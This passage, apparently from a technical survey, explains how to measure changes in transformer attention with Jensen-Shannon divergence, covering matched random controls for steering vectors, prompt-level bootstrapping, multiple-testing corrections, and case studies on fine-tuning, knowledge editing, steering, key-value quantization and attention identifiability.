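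For fine-tuning, a researcher could train the same model twice, with a different random seed or order of examples each time, and use the divergence between the two results as a baseline. Steering involves no such training, so it needs a different baseline.

### Random directions of equal length

The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same norm, added at the same layer and positions. It estimates how much adding an arbitrary vector of that norm changes attention. This change is rarely zero, because a random vector is almost never perpendicular to all the differences between keys.

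In query steering, two vectors of the same length can produce different JSDs, because the JSD depends on how much the keys vary along the steering direction. In a head of dimension 128, a random direction has on average 1/128, or 0.8%, of the keys' total variance. A steering vector along a direction with 10% of the variance would produce about 13 times the JSD of a random one of the same length, whatever concept it represents.

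The effect on the output varies in the same way. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors extracted at two points in a prompt, just before the answer and at the end of the scenario text. When the vectors were rescaled to the same length, the average JSD between the steered and unsteered answer choices was 0.1124 nats for the first and 0.0021 for the second, a 54-fold difference.

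*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tests whether models can report changes to their own computation, argues that a random control vector of the same length as the steering vector is systematically too weak. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses, so it disrupts the model less. The steering vector can then seem special merely because it disrupts the model more.

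### Matching the change in output

The remedy is to rescale the random vector until it changes the model's predictions as much as the steering vector does. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* chooses the length $\eta$ that minimises the gap between the two average output divergences:

$$\eta^* = \arg\min_\eta \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\bar D(\eta)] - \mathbb{E}[\bar D_{\text{int}}]\,\big|$$

where $\bar D$ is the JSD between the baseline and altered next-token distributions, averaged over the positions of a fixed text. The search succeeded for Qwen2.5-7B, with 0.231 for the random direction against a target of 0.234. For Mistral-7B it ended at 0.080 against 0.057, so the control was about 40% too disruptive. The other six models had only a random direction of fixed length.

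Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, matched more closely. Ferrara steered models with a "pain direction", which separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of other feelings, and tested whether the models reported it. For each steering strength, Ferrara rescaled three random directions until their output JSD was within 3% of the pain direction's, using the models' own unsteered answers to 16 tasks as the fixed text. The random vectors were then between 0.94 and 1.31 times as long as the pain vector, so matching on length instead would have made some of them too weak and others slightly too disruptive.

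Both papers match on output divergence, and neither measures attention. Applying their control to attention JSD takes one further step, which is to compute it for the steering vector and for each matched random vector on the same texts. For a vector $v$ added to the residual stream at a small strength $c$, both divergences are approximately quadratic:

$$\text{output JSD} \approx \tfrac{c^2}{8}\, v^\top F v, \qquad \text{attention JSD} \approx \tfrac{c^2}{8}\, v^\top A v$$

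The matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction, and $A$ does the same for the attention rows. Dividing one by the other removes $c$. What remains is the amount of attention change per unit of output change, and comparing vectors at matched output divergence compares exactly this ratio. A hypothetical example shows how it can reverse the conclusion:

| Vector | Length | Output JSD | Attention JSD |
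|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 1 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| Random, equal length | 1 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Random, matched output | 2 | 0.080 | 0.060 |

When the two vectors have equal length, the steering vector changes attention more than three times as much as the random one. When they have the same effect on the predictions, the steering vector changes attention slightly less, so its high divergence reflects how strongly it affects the model overall rather than a particular effect on attention. If the matched random vector had given a divergence of 0.010, the steering vector would have changed attention five times as much as its effect on the predictions would suggest.

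Under the same formulas, if a control's output divergence is 40% too high, its attention JSD will also be about 40% too high, but a 3% error hardly matters. The approximation fails at higher strengths, so it is safer there to plot attention JSD against output JSD at several strengths.

The choice of calibration prompts also affects the comparison. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) matches KL divergence on neutral prompts that aren't used for testing. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) matches it to within 10% on 48 prompts about other behaviours. Matching on such prompts leaves the effect on the target behaviour free to differ, which suits a study of behaviour. For attention JSD, calibration prompts of the same kind as the test prompts are better, because the aim is to equalise the output change on the texts where attention is compared.

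Even a matched random vector has some effect. In *SteerCheck*, random directions produced on average 26.5% of the steering vector's effect on a behaviour score. Raj found an average effect near zero, but used a score that can rise or fall, so opposite effects can cancel. Attention JSD is never negative, so its average over random vectors will always be positive. The relevant test is whether the steering vector's JSD exceeds that average by more than the random vectors' JSDs differ from one another.

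Comparison with random directions also can't establish that a change is specific to one concept. In *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, vectors for other personas had 94% to 99% of the effect of the matching persona's vector. Luo, Liang and Xuan used a different control, rebuilding the vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within pairs. A quarter of the rebuilt vectors still had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original, so they kept much of its direction. Comparison with a vector for an unrelated concept, rescaled to produce the same output divergence, tests more directly whether the attention change is specific.

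### Prompts as the sampling unit

Two hundred prompts of 100 tokens give 20,000 query positions, but only 200 independent samples. Rows from one prompt share its words and topic, and treating them as independent can make the standard error up to ten times too small. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts avoids this:

1. For each prompt, average the JSD under steering and under the matched controls in the same way.
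2. Subtract the control average from the steering average.
3. Draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the rows of a prompt together, and recompute the mean difference. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Ferrara resampled 101 scenarios as whole blocks because each scenario appeared in several trials. Prompts written from the same template also belong in one block.

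The test compares the intervention's attention JSD with the control's, because almost any intervention produces a JSD above zero. With enough data, even a trivial difference from the control can be statistically significant. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which had 11,216 pairs of trials, the interval for the models' ability to detect interventions excluded zero, although they ranked only about 50.07% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%. The paper therefore used an equivalence test to establish how large the effect could still be. For attention JSD, the corresponding figure is the upper confidence limit on the difference from the control.

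Resampling prompts does not account for the choice of random directions. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random direction, which alone shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength. If $b$ of $B$ random directions give a value at least as large as the steering vector's, the p-value is $(1+b)/(B+1)$. The smallest possible p-value is 0.25 with Ferrara's three directions and 0.048 with Raj's 20, which is why Raj treats the comparison as descriptive. Luo, Liang and Xuan needed at least 299 directions to test three kinds of control at the 0.01 level, and used 320.

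### Testing hundreds of heads

If an intervention has no special effect on any of 1,024 heads, testing each at the 0.05 level will still flag about 51 of them. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.000049 for 1,024 heads. Gao and colleagues used this correction when they compared layers. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,024, the next smallest with 0.05/1,023, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Such corrections can change a conclusion even with few tests. At the lowest steering strength for which *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* discusses corrections, the 95% intervals for both steering directions excluded zero, but the corrected p-values were 0.0549, just above the 0.05 level.

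A test based only on random directions needs more than 20,000 of them to reach a threshold of 0.000049. A more practical method uses the largest value over all heads. The researcher computes each head's JSD under, for example, 99 matched random directions, and standardises it by that head's own mean and spread, so that focused heads and heads with strong sinks are each compared with themselves. The researcher then takes the highest standardised value for each direction, which gives 99 maxima. A head is significant at the 0.05 level, after correction for testing 1,024 heads, if its standardised value under steering exceeds the fifth-largest maximum.

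For an exploratory map of heads, controlling the false discovery rate is often enough. This limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged heads, rather than the probability of having any false positives at all. The flagged heads then need testing on new prompts, because selecting the highest values favors heads whose values are high partly by chance.

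## What attention change shows that output change does not

An intervention can change a model's attention, its output, both or neither. A researcher who measures only the output cannot tell whether the attention changed. The table below counts a change only if it is larger than the change a matched control produces on the same texts.

| | Output hardly changes | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention hardly changes | The intervention is weak, or these texts don't trigger its effects | The intervention probably acts through values or MLPs |
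| Attention changes | The heads now read similar content from other tokens, or another change compensates | The intervention may act through attention, or attention may change as a by-product |

These are the likeliest explanations, and none is certain. The arithmetic of a single head shows why. Suppose the model has to choose between two answers, and let $c_j$ be the amount that token $j$ would add to their logit difference if the head gave it all its attention. The head then adds $\sum_j \alpha_j c_j$. If an intervention changes the weights to $\alpha'_j$ and the tokens' contributions to $c'_j$, the amount the head adds changes by

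$$\sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)\,c_j \;+\; \sum_j \alpha'_j\,(c'_j - c_j)$$

The first sum is the effect of moving attention, and the second is the effect of changing what the tokens carry. A hypothetical head with two tokens gives these results:

| Intervention | Weights | Contributions $c$ | Effect of moved attention | Effect of changed values | Head adds | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
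| None | (0.6, 0.4) | (2, 0) | – | – | 1.2 | – |
| Moves attention | (0.2, 0.8) | (2, 0) | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.086 |
| Changes values | (0.6, 0.4) | (4, 0) | 0 | +1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Does both | (0.2, 0.8) | (2, 1) | −0.8 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 0.086 |

The last intervention left the output unchanged, but it produced the same JSD as the intervention that cut the head's contribution by two thirds.

When the output changes and attention doesn't, the intervention is probably acting through the values or MLPs. Refusal steering is close to this case, since Cheng and colleagues found that it kept most of its effect with the attention weights frozen. But a low average JSD can hide a large change in a few heads. The opposite case, in which attention changes and the output doesn't, is easy to produce on purpose, as Jain and Wallace did with adversarial attention weights. A change in attention that is harmless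 on one set of texts may still do damage on another.

Almost any change to the residual stream alters attention in later layers, whether or not the output depends on that attention. So when attention and output both change, only a causal test, such as restoring the original attention weights, can show whether the attention change caused the output change.

### Fine-tuning: which layers and heads changed

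A test score measures how well a fine-tuned model does its task, but not which parts of the model changed during training. Hao and colleagues used attention JSD to find what changed when they fine-tuned the 24-layer version of BERT on datasets for sentiment, paraphrase detection and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Attention changed little except in the last layers. BERT is long out of date, so this finding is mainly of historical interest, but two of their further comparisons apply to any model.

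The first compared the layers' outputs. Hao and colleagues restored the original weights in the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, and measured how far the last layer's output moved. Their distance was 1 minus the average correlation between matched directions in the two sets of activations. Restoring any one of layers 0 to 10 moved the output little, but restoring a middle or late layer moved it more. Fine-tuning had therefore changed what the middle layers computed while barely changing where they attended, which attention JSD alone would not have shown.

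The second comparison used two models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. On the two larger datasets, the two models' attention was similar in the lower and middle layers and diverged in the last layers, which had also changed most from the original BERT. Some of the change in those layers must depend on the seed rather than the task, so the JSD between the original and the fine-tuned model overstates how much change the task required. On a smaller paraphrase dataset, the two models already diverged at the ninth layer.

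Proskurina and colleagues compared the same JSD with a graph-based distance of their own in their Russian and English models of sentence acceptability. They drew a graph for each head, linking two tokens wherever the attention weight reached a threshold such as 0.1, and computed features such as the number of loops. In the Russian BERT, the graph distance rose steadily from the lowest layers upward. In the English one, the most noticeable changes came in the last four layers. The graph distance and JSD followed different trends in both languages, especially in the first six layers, and they concluded that JSD misses small changes in the lower layers.

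JSD registers such changes, but only as very small values. If a weight rises from 0.09 to 0.11 in a row with two tokens, it crosses the threshold and adds a link to the graph, but the JSD is only about 0.0006 nats. The graph distance is also based on correlation, which ignores the absolute size of a change, so a high graph distance in a low layer doesn't mean that attention changed a lot there. JSD was more informative about the kind of error. The graph distance was about the same for every kind, while JSD differed between them and, in the Russian models, was higher in the upper layers for sentences with faulty syntax.

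Attention can change most in the early layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to write summaries and measured the change in attention by KL divergence, not JSD. The largest value was 0.024, in layer 2, and layer 3 also changed noticeably. For changes this small, JSD is about a quarter of KL divergence, so the layer 2 value corresponds to a JSD of roughly 0.006 nats if the paper used natural logarithms. Attention entropy fell in 62% of heads, which means their attention became concentrated on fewer tokens.

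Attention can also become more spread out, depending on the training method. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) measured attention change by Wasserstein distance (earth mover's distance). When the classifier read only the special first token, fine-tuning greatly increased the entropy of attention in the last three layers. The paper attributes this to the token having to gather information from the whole sentence. A classifier that averages all the tokens has less need for this change. JSD would register both narrowing and spreading of attention but could not distinguish them, so it is useful to report the change in entropy as well.

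The studies so far locate change without testing whether the changed layers matter. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, measured both the changes and the layers' effect on performance. They studied RankLLaMA, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA to rank documents by relevance to a search query. In one experiment, they restored the original attention weights in chosen layers and recorded the effect on NDCG, a ranking score with a maximum of 1. The original model scored 0.199 and the fine-tuned one 0.911. Keeping the fine-tuned attention weights only in a block of six layers between layers 10 and 18 raised the score by more than 0.4 over the original model. Some of this gain may come from the MLPs, which kept their fine-tuned weights throughout.

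The other experiment used shares of attention, rather than JSD, to measure where attention had moved. For each head, Perlman and colleagues excluded the attention sink and computed what share of the remaining attention fell on particular kinds of token pair, averaged over 1,000 matching queries and documents.

- Attention from the document to the query rose throughout layers 8 to 22.
- Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell from layer 20 onward.
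- Attention between identical words mostly fell from layer 11 onward, although word matching is a classic signal of relevance.

The first two increases cover the layers that mattered most for ranking, though layer 29 was also important and lies outside both ranges. Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational, and returning the attention matrices to their original weights may undo changes to the OV circuit as well as the QK circuit. The overlap is still more informative than either result alone, because the ranking scores show which layers matter and the attention shares suggest what the heads in those layers learned to do.

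Attention can also change consistently when scores do not. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) compared models that answer questions about images, with and without a stage of reinforcement learning. Scores on fine-grained tests improved inconsistently. But under every training recipe, the average attention weight from the model's written reasoning tokens to image tokens increased in the middle and late layers and hardly changed in the early layers. If each model wrote its own reasoning, some of the difference could come from the text rather than the training. The consistency shows that reinforcement learning changes attention in a recognisable way, but not that this change explains any gain in accuracy.

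### Knowledge editing: damage that the target score misses

Knowledge editing gives the strongest evidence that attention change is connected to side effects. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used ROME to insert false facts into the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in New York. ROME changes weights in a single MLP layer and leaves the attention heads' weights unchanged.

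Wang and colleagues tested 1,683 facts, editing one at a time. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the intended answer above the alternative. The intended answer is the new fact in the first two rows and the true answer in the other three. The last column shows results with an added penalty on attention change, described below.

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit | With the penalty |
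|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 20.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| The edited fact, reworded | 17.7 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| A different subject, such as the Louvre | 82.4 | about 80 | 80.9 |
| A different fact about the edited subject | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 |
| A different subject, after a sentence stating the new fact | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 |

The edit looks almost perfect on the first three tests, but the last two show severe damage whenever the edited subject appears in the prompt. For example, the edited model tends to answer "New York" when asked for the colour of the Eiffel Tower.

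Wang and colleagues suspected that attention heads were attending too heavily to the edited subject. They compared the last token's attention rows before and after the edit, using KL divergence rather than JSD, and summed the result over heads and the layers where attention most affected the answer. This total correlated with the probability the model gave to the inserted answer where it was wrong, at 0.62 for different facts about the same subject and 0.49 for different subjects. Attention change therefore accounts for about 38% and 24% of the variance, which makes it a useful warning sign but not a replacement for a direct test.

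To find which part of the change mattered, the study took the largest change in any one head's attention to the edited subject in each layer and added these up over the layers. This sum had correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 with the wrong answer. The same sum for attention to the other tokens gave 0.42 and 0.49, and adding up the changes on the subject over all heads gave 0.50 and 0.43. A large change in one head therefore predicted errors somewhat better than the change added up over all heads, which is a further reason to report the highest values as well as the mean. But for different facts about the same subject, the total KL divergence predicted errors better than any of these narrower measures.

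Attention change and errors could be correlated because stronger edits increase both. Wang and colleagues therefore copied the original attention weights back into ten consecutive layers of the edited model, which reduced the probability of the wrong answer by 54.0% in one test and 89.6% in the other.

Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction, adds a penalty while ROME is computing the edit:

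1. In each layer of the original model, find the highest weight that any head gives from the last token to the edited subject.
2. Select the heads in the edited model that exceed this weight.
3. For those heads only, penalise the KL divergence between the original and the edited attention row.

The penalty recovered about 60% of the loss on different subjects and 23% of the loss on different facts about the same subject. It lowered the score on reworded versions of the edited fact by about 3 percentage points. Penalising all heads instead of only the selected ones made the edit less successful and did less to preserve the facts that should have stayed the same. Some of the attention change was therefore harmless or even useful to the edit.

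Wang and colleagues found the damage with output tests and measured the change in attention on the same prompts, so their study doesn't show that attention change could have revealed the damage before anyone tested for it. The penalty is better evidence, because it uses only prompts about the edited fact yet reduced errors on other prompts. Attention change on the target prompts must therefore carry some information about side effects elsewhere. A weaker edit would also do less damage, but when Wang and colleagues weakened ROME by adjusting its ordinary settings, they got a worse balance between successful edits and preserved facts.

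### Steering: direction, location and side effects

*Steering Where to Listen*, the study of models that process sound, compared three methods, and only steering with a vector derived from instructions clearly raised the share of attention on audio tokens. The researchers then tested whether this attention change, which they did not measure by JSD, held information that the model's answers did not. They used 500 recordings, each of which joined three sounds, such as a dog, a rooster and someone speaking French, with a second of noise between them. To find the dog, they derived a steering vector from a question about where the dog is. They then slid a window the length of one clip along the recording and chose the position where steering most increased the share of attention, relative to the unsteered run. The table gives the percentage of the correct interval that the chosen window covered.

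| Method | Qwen2-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Asking the model for the start time | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| Largest relative increase in attention | 60.9 | 68.7 |

Asked directly for the time of each sound, Qwen2-Audio did little better than chance. Audio Flamingo 3 mostly gave times near the start of the recording, so its answers covered 98.9% of the interval for the first sound and 7.9% for the last. The attention change gave much better results overall, although for the middle sound in Audio Flamingo 3 it covered 48.3%, not far above the 41.6% expected by chance. The models evidently had information about when each sound occurred that their answers did not convey. JSD could not replace the relative increase here because it has no sign. The test locates each sound from the attention weights, not from the steered model's answers, so it doesn't show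 that steering would improve those answers.

Other steering studies use signed measures for the same reason. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds a concept to a model's activations and gives the model a list of candidate words. For a few selected heads, it then maps how much more or less the last prompt token attends to each token in the prompt. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) compares steering with rewording the prompt in models answering questions about images that contradict common knowledge. In LLaVA-Next, asking about "this" object instead of "most" such objects increased the attention on image tokens by 13%, and a steering vector increased it to 40%. The paper calls the shift from steering much stronger, but 13% is an increase and 40% is a level, so their ratio doesn't measure how much stronger.

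Attention may also help explain why two steering methods with similar scores have different side effects. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, compared adding a vector at every token with adding one only at a few tokens of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods had similar average scores for expressing a chosen concept while following instructions (0.736 for every token and 0.758 for prompt-only, on a scale from 0 to 2). Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 79.0% without steering to 10.7% with the vector at every token and 50.5% with the prompt-only vector.

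Bao and colleagues looked for the reason in heatmaps of attention weights. When the vector was applied at every token, attention shifted heavily to the first token of the text, and three of the eight heads almost stopped attending to the instruction. The prompt-only vector changed attention in fewer places. The loss of attention to the instruction resembles what Luo and colleagues found with query steering, where performance fell as important tokens lost attention.

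The heatmaps are weak evidence, however. They show absolute differences in attention weights, with no JSD or other summary statistic, and cover only one concept (dates and publication details), one instruction ("How can I make a cake?") and one layer, the first after the steering. The maths scores for Gemma 2 2B are also not a fair comparison, because the prompt-only vector hardly worked on those longer prompts, scoring 0.33 out of 2 for including the concept, against 1.18 for the vector at every token. In Qwen2.5-32B both vectors scored about 1.02, and maths accuracy was 78.2% with the prompt-only vector and 6.6% with the vector at every token. The difference in side effects is therefore real, at least in the larger model, but whether attention explains it remains open. A direct test would be to compute attention JSD for each of the 50 concepts in the maths test and compare it with the loss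 of accuracy.

### Compressed keys and values: checking the mechanism

*Quantized Keys Steal Attention* (Tuncer, Becker and Pfeil, 2026) reports attention JSD together with the error in the attention blocks' output and the quality of the final result. It studies models that generate a video in chunks. These models store the keys and values of earlier chunks, and storing each number in 2 bits instead of 16 saves memory but badly distorts the video.

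Rounding the stored keys raises some attention scores and lowers others, with an average change of zero. But softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns these balanced errors into a bias toward the stored tokens. Suppose rounding raises half of the stored tokens' scores by 1 and lowers the other half by 1. Their exponentials are multiplied by 2.72 or 0.37, which average 1.54. If the stored tokens had half of the attention before rounding, they now have 61%, and the current chunk's share falls by the same amount.

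Tuncer and colleagues correct this by subtracting a small amount $b_i$ from each stored token's score. If $\delta_i$ is the rounding error in the score and $\sigma_i^2$ its variance, then

$$b_i = \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\delta_i}\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_i^2$$

In the example, the exact correction is 0.43, which returns the stored tokens' share to 50%. The researchers use an approximation because it takes less compute. Here it gives 0.5, which overshoots slightly, to 48%. They observed a similar overshoot in practice.

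The example also shows why both JSD and attention mass are worth measuring. Suppose the stored tokens whose scores rise and those whose scores fall began with equal weight. Rounding then gives a JSD of 0.056 nats. The exact correction removes the whole shift in attention mass but reduces the JSD only to 0.045 nats. The remaining JSD comes from attention that moved between stored tokens, which the correction can't reverse.

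In MAGI-1, a video model with 4.5 billion parameters, the correction substantially lowered attention JSD at 2 bits. At 4 bits, where JSD was already low, the correction lowered it only modestly. The squared error in the attention blocks' output followed the same trend. On a video quality benchmark, the model scored 78.27 with its original keys and values, 70.24 at 2 bits, and 78.02 at 2 bits with the correction.

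The fall in JSD shows that the correction brings the attention rows closer to the original ones, as the proposed mechanism predicts. The quality scores alone would show that the correction works but not why. Tuncer and colleagues pool their results over heads, layers and generation steps, so the JSD values don't show where in the model the damage occurs. They also compress the stored values, and JSD can't detect the direct effect of rounding them. The error in the attention output includes this effect as well as the change in attention weights, so it better measures the total damage, while JSD isolates the part that comes from the weights.

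Tuncer and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Compressing the stored keys and values to 2 bits generally made the models worse at predicting a fixed text, and the correction reduced the damage. In some settings, the corrected model predicted the text better than the uncompressed one. The researchers don't take this as evidence that the correction improves models in general, but the result illustrates that an attention pattern closer to the baseline's doesn't necessarily give better predictions.

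## When attention changes and the output does not

A head's output is a weighted average, and different weights can produce the same average. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are single numbers, 0, 1 and 2, instead of vectors. The baseline row is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and an intervention changes it to (0.5, 0, 0.5). The outputs are

$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1, \qquad 0.5 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$$

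The JSD between the two attention rows is 0.274 nats, or 40% of the maximum, and 60% of the attention weight has moved. But the head adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream as before, so the change in its attention can't affect anything later in the model.

Any row of the form $(a, 1-2a, a)$ gives an output of 1. The two extremes, (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), put their weight on entirely different tokens, so the JSD between them is the maximum, 0.693 nats, even though the output is the same. Softmax weights can come very close to the second extreme. Raising both outer tokens' scores by 5 turns the baseline row into (0.495, 0.010, 0.495), which gives the same output and a JSD of 0.25 nats from the baseline.

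### More tokens than value dimensions

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that real heads have the same freedom when the text is long enough. Let $f_j = v_j W_O$ be the vector that token $j$ would contribute if it had all the attention. Changing each weight $\alpha_j$ by $\varepsilon_j$ leaves the output the same and the row a valid distribution if

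$$\sum_j \varepsilon_j f_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j \varepsilon_j = 0, \qquad \alpha_j + \varepsilon_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j$$

1. The first condition amounts to at most $d_v$ independent equations, where $d_v$ is the dimension of the value vectors.
2. The second adds one more equation. With $n$ tokens there are $n$ unknowns, so at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions satisfy both conditions.
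3. The third condition limits how far the row can move. Every softmax weight is positive, so a small step is always possible, and the largest step is the one that brings the first weight to zero. In the example the direction is (1, −2, 1), and a step of 0.3 leads from the baseline to (0.5, 0, 0.5).

BERT's heads have 64 value dimensions, so with a text of 128 tokens, an attention distribution can change in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output. With 128 value dimensions, a common size in current models, and 1,000 tokens, there are at least 871 such directions.

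The number of directions does not determine how large the JSD can be. If the baseline row in the example were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the furthest row with the same output would be (0.97, 0.03, 0), and the JSD between the two would be only 0.006 nats. A head that concentrates its attention on one token can change its attention only slightly without changing its output, unless other tokens have nearly the same value vector as that token.

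Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that this proof assumes the weights can be chosen freely, but a head has to compute them from queries and keys. The scores for a whole text form a matrix whose rank (its number of independent rows) can't exceed the key dimension. They trained a small transformer with 64 key dimensions on film reviews. For each review in a sample, they constructed 1,000 random attention patterns that gave the same output as the original. Every pattern required a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce. Because they tested only random patterns, the head may still be able to produce other alternatives that leave the output unchanged. They concluded that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, but not unique.

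A similar limit applies when a researcher steers one head's queries. For a small steering vector $\lambda r$, with keys and values fixed, the rule for small score shifts gives a change in output of about

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt d}\sum_j \alpha_j\,(f_j - \bar f)\,\big((k_j - \bar k)\cdot r\big)$$

where bars denote averages under the baseline weights. The sum is zero only if the keys' match with $r$ is uncorrelated with every component of the values. If keys and values have the same dimension, this usually gives as many equations as $r$ has components, so an exact solution is exceptional. A direction that changes attention a lot and the output only slightly is more plausible.

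### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of each row that cannot affect the output. Their effective attention is the original row minus its projection onto the directions that satisfy the first condition above, $\sum_j \varepsilon_j f_j = 0$. In the three-token example, both rows become (0, 0.2, 0.4), as they should, since they are equivalent. But these weights sum to 0.6, and in other cases some are negative, so effective attention is not a probability distribution and JSD does not apply to it.

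*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) removes only the directions that satisfy both equations, which keeps each row's sum at 1. Both example rows then become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The resulting weights can be negative, although the paper claims to prove that they never are. With the same values, the row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). A researcher can compare two such rows by Euclidean distance, but not in general by JSD.

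Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested whether the correction changes conclusions about BERT. They fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks and compared standard and effective attention from the special first token in the last layer. Under standard attention, the separator was among the two most attended kinds of token in four of the five tasks. Under effective attention, it kept that prominence in only one task, and more weight went to nouns, verbs and pronouns. Attention to the first token hardly differed between the two measures.

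However, when Sun and Marasović used cosine similarity to compare attention before and after fine-tuning, the last two layers changed most with or without the correction. The late-layer change that Hao and colleagues found in BERT with JSD is therefore unlikely to consist only of changes that the value vectors cancel out.

Effective attention has two drawbacks for comparing a baseline run with an intervened run. It removes only directions with exactly no effect, so a direction with a tiny effect remains in full. It also depends on the value vectors, so if the intervention changes them, the effective attention rows can differ even when the original attention rows are identical.

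### Tokens with short value vectors

Attention can also move between tokens that contribute almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution as $\alpha_j \lVert f_j \rVert$, its attention weight times the length of its transformed value vector. In one BERT head these lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the contributions of two tokens with equal weights could differ by a factor of 13.

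In BERT, attention weight and the length of the vector it multiplies partly cancel for tokens that act as attention sinks. Over 992 Wikipedia passages, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69 for separators and −0.34 for the special first token, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Separators therefore contributed little despite their large weights, which supports the suggestion by Clark and colleagues that a head attends to them when its function doesn't apply. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its vector length, but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

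A researcher can rescale these norm-weighted contributions to sum to 1 and compute JSD on them. Suppose a head has two sinks and two ordinary tokens, and an intervention changes its row from (0.8, 0.1, 0.06, 0.04) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.06, 0.04). The JSD between the two rows is 0.310 nats. If the sinks' vectors have length 0.01 and the ordinary tokens' vectors have length 1, the norm-weighted JSD is 0.028 nats. Rescaling discards the total contribution, so the researcher should also report the change in that total.

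Norm weighting does not fix the example with values 0, 1 and 2. The rescaled contributions are (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0, 1), and their JSD is again 0.274 nats. Vector lengths don't show how the vectors combine, and here the drop in the second token's contribution exactly offsets the rise in the third's. The contribution weights of Cunningham and Cirone also account for direction, but they measure each token separately, so moving attention between two tokens with identical value vectors would still count as a change.

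### Changes that disappear after the head

A head's output can change without changing the model's prediction. Another head in the same layer may add the opposite change, or a later layer may cancel it. Later layers may also be unaffected, because each component reads only some directions of the residual stream. To distinguish these cases from one where the new attention weights give the same weighted average of value vectors, a researcher can record the head's output, the whole attention block's output and the residual stream after each later layer. The first measurement shows whether the head's output changed, and the others show where the difference disappears, if it does.

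The final softmax can also hide a change. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and favours one by 8 logits. If an intervention reduces the gap to 6, the answer's probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. The logit difference would clearly show this change, but a divergence between the output distributions would be close to zero.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

JSD became part of this question in 2019, when Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights as different as possible from a trained model's own that still gave nearly the same prediction. For each text they kept the rest of the model (usually a recurrent network with one attention layer) fixed and looked for $k$ alternative rows $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ that maximise

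$$\sum_{i} \mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha\big) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}\big)$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the original row. The first sum moves the alternatives away from the original, and the second moves them away from one another. The total variation distance between the new and original predictions could not exceed 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering.

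For many texts, the search found attention rows whose JSD from the original row was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the model originally attended most to "waste". An alternative row put its weight mainly on "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with either row. Randomly shuffling the original weights over the words of this review changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, a few words seemed to provide most of the evidence, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

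Much of this freedom has the same source as in the three-token example. A classifier with two classes reduces its attention-weighted average to one number, so an alternative attention row has to satisfy only two equations, one that keeps this number the same and one that makes the weights sum to 1. A film review of 179 words, the average length in one dataset, leaves at least 177 directions in which the weights can change without changing the output. A sentence of 19 words leaves 17, even though it has far fewer words than the hidden states have dimensions.

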